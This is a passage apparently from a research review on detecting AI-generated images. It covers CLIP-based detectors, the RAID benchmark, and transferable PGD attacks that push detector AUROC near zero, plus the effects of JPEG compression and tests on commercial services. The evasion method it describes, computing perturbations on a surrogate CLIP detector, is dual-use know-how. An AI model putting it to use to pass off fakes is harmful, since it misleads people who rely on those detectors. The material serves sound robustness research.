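Half the images in each test set are real, so chance accuracy is 50%. The classifiers in the second and third rows use the same kind of encoder and the same training images, so the gain depends on leaving the encoder frozen. When CLIP's encoder was fully trained, it also relied on GAN traces.

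CLIP's contrastive loss may have little to do with how well its encoder helps detect AI-generated images. Frozen encoders trained on ImageNet's labels did much worse than CLIP's, even with the same ResNet-50 design, but CLIP also learned from far more images and from captions. Ojha and colleagues credit the variety of the images and the detail in the captions. They did not train an encoder on CLIP's images with a different loss. Fang and colleagues made that kind of comparison when they studied CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, and it led them to credit the images.

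The detector can also perform poorly under ordinary distribution shift. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested the published version on images from four diffusion-based generators, saved with the same format and compression as the matching real photographs. Its AUROC was only 0.68, but rose to 0.95 when they retrained its linear layer on images of this kind.

Ojha and colleagues tested evasion by blurring and compressing the images. The detector was generally robust to both changes, but its training augmentations had included both, and neither was chosen to fool it. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP features depend little on the faint pixel patterns that other detectors use, and predicted that this would give some immunity to deliberate attacks on those patterns.

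### Attacks optimised against image detectors

That expectation was correct but incomplete. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors with PGD and tested how well each attack transferred to the others. The table shows the retrained Ojha detector's AUROC on images altered by at most 16/255. The percentage drops in the paper imply an AUROC of about 0.91 on these images without an attack.

| Detectors used to compute the attack | AUROC of the Ojha detector |
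|---|---|
| A ResNet-50 detector | 0.84 |
| Another detector based on CLIP | 0.08 |
| All six other detectors | 0.12 |
| The Ojha detector itself | 0.00 |

An attack on the pixel patterns that a ResNet-50 uses barely affects a CLIP-based detector. But CLIP is public and, as earlier tests showed, easy to fool, so an attacker without access to the target detector can use another CLIP-based detector to compute the changes to an image.

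An AUROC near 0 means that the detector rates almost every real image as more likely to be fake than almost every actual fake. AUROC can fall this far because Eddoubi and colleagues altered both kinds of image. Suppose fakes score 0.8 and real images 0.2, and an attack can shift any score by 0.35. Altering only the fakes lowers their scores to 0.45, which is still above 0.2. Altering the real images as well raises their scores to 0.55, which reverses the ranking. An attacker who altered only fakes would therefore reduce AUROC less, although the fakes in this example would still pass as real at a threshold of 0.5.

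As a control, random noise with the same limit on each pixel lowered the seven detectors' AUROC by an average of 10% to 16%, depending on the size of the limit. The optimised attack lowered it by 65% to 87%, even though it never used the detector under test. Chosen changes also harmed malware detectors more than random ones did.

Contrastive training aimed specifically at fake images did not protect detectors from attack. Two of the seven detectors come from DRCT, which trains contrastively with copies of images reconstructed by a diffusion model. Attacks computed on these two detectors cut their AUROC to 0.00 and 0.03.

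To make such tests easier to run, Eddoubi and colleagues released RAID, a set of 216,000 images altered to fool all seven detectors at once. They used it to test CoDE, whose encoder was trained with a contrastive loss designed for detecting generated images. At 16/255, CoDE's AUROC fell from 0.89 on unaltered images to 0.65, while that of a detector using DINOv2's features fell from 0.85 to 0.73. This doesn't prove that the contrastive loss caused the larger drop, because attacks of this kind transfer best to detectors that resemble the ones used to make them.

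Newer detectors are not reliably safer. On the same images, DDA, from 2025, fell from 0.93 to 0.34, and OmniAID, from 2026, fell from 0.78 to 0.15. *RAID* can show that a detector is weak, but a detector that does well on it might still fail against an attack made for that detector. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that detectors that need no training, and instead measure how well a generator can reconstruct an image, are also vulnerable. It also notes that few studies test adversarial robustness compared with the number of new detectors.

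Sharing an image online may undo part of an attack, because the image is often compressed. With changes of 16/255, JPEG compression reduced the Ojha detector's AUROC loss from 87% to 45%, which still left the detector at about chance. With changes of 8/255, it reduced the loss from 75% to 21%. However, the attack did not account for compression, and an attacker could do so when computing the changes. Changes of 16/255 can also be visible, so Eddoubi and colleagues do not call them imperceptible.

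Finally, they ran a small test of two commercial services on 50 generated images, with and without the changes. The changes reduced Sightengine's accuracy from 66% to 0% and HIVE's from 60% to 44%.
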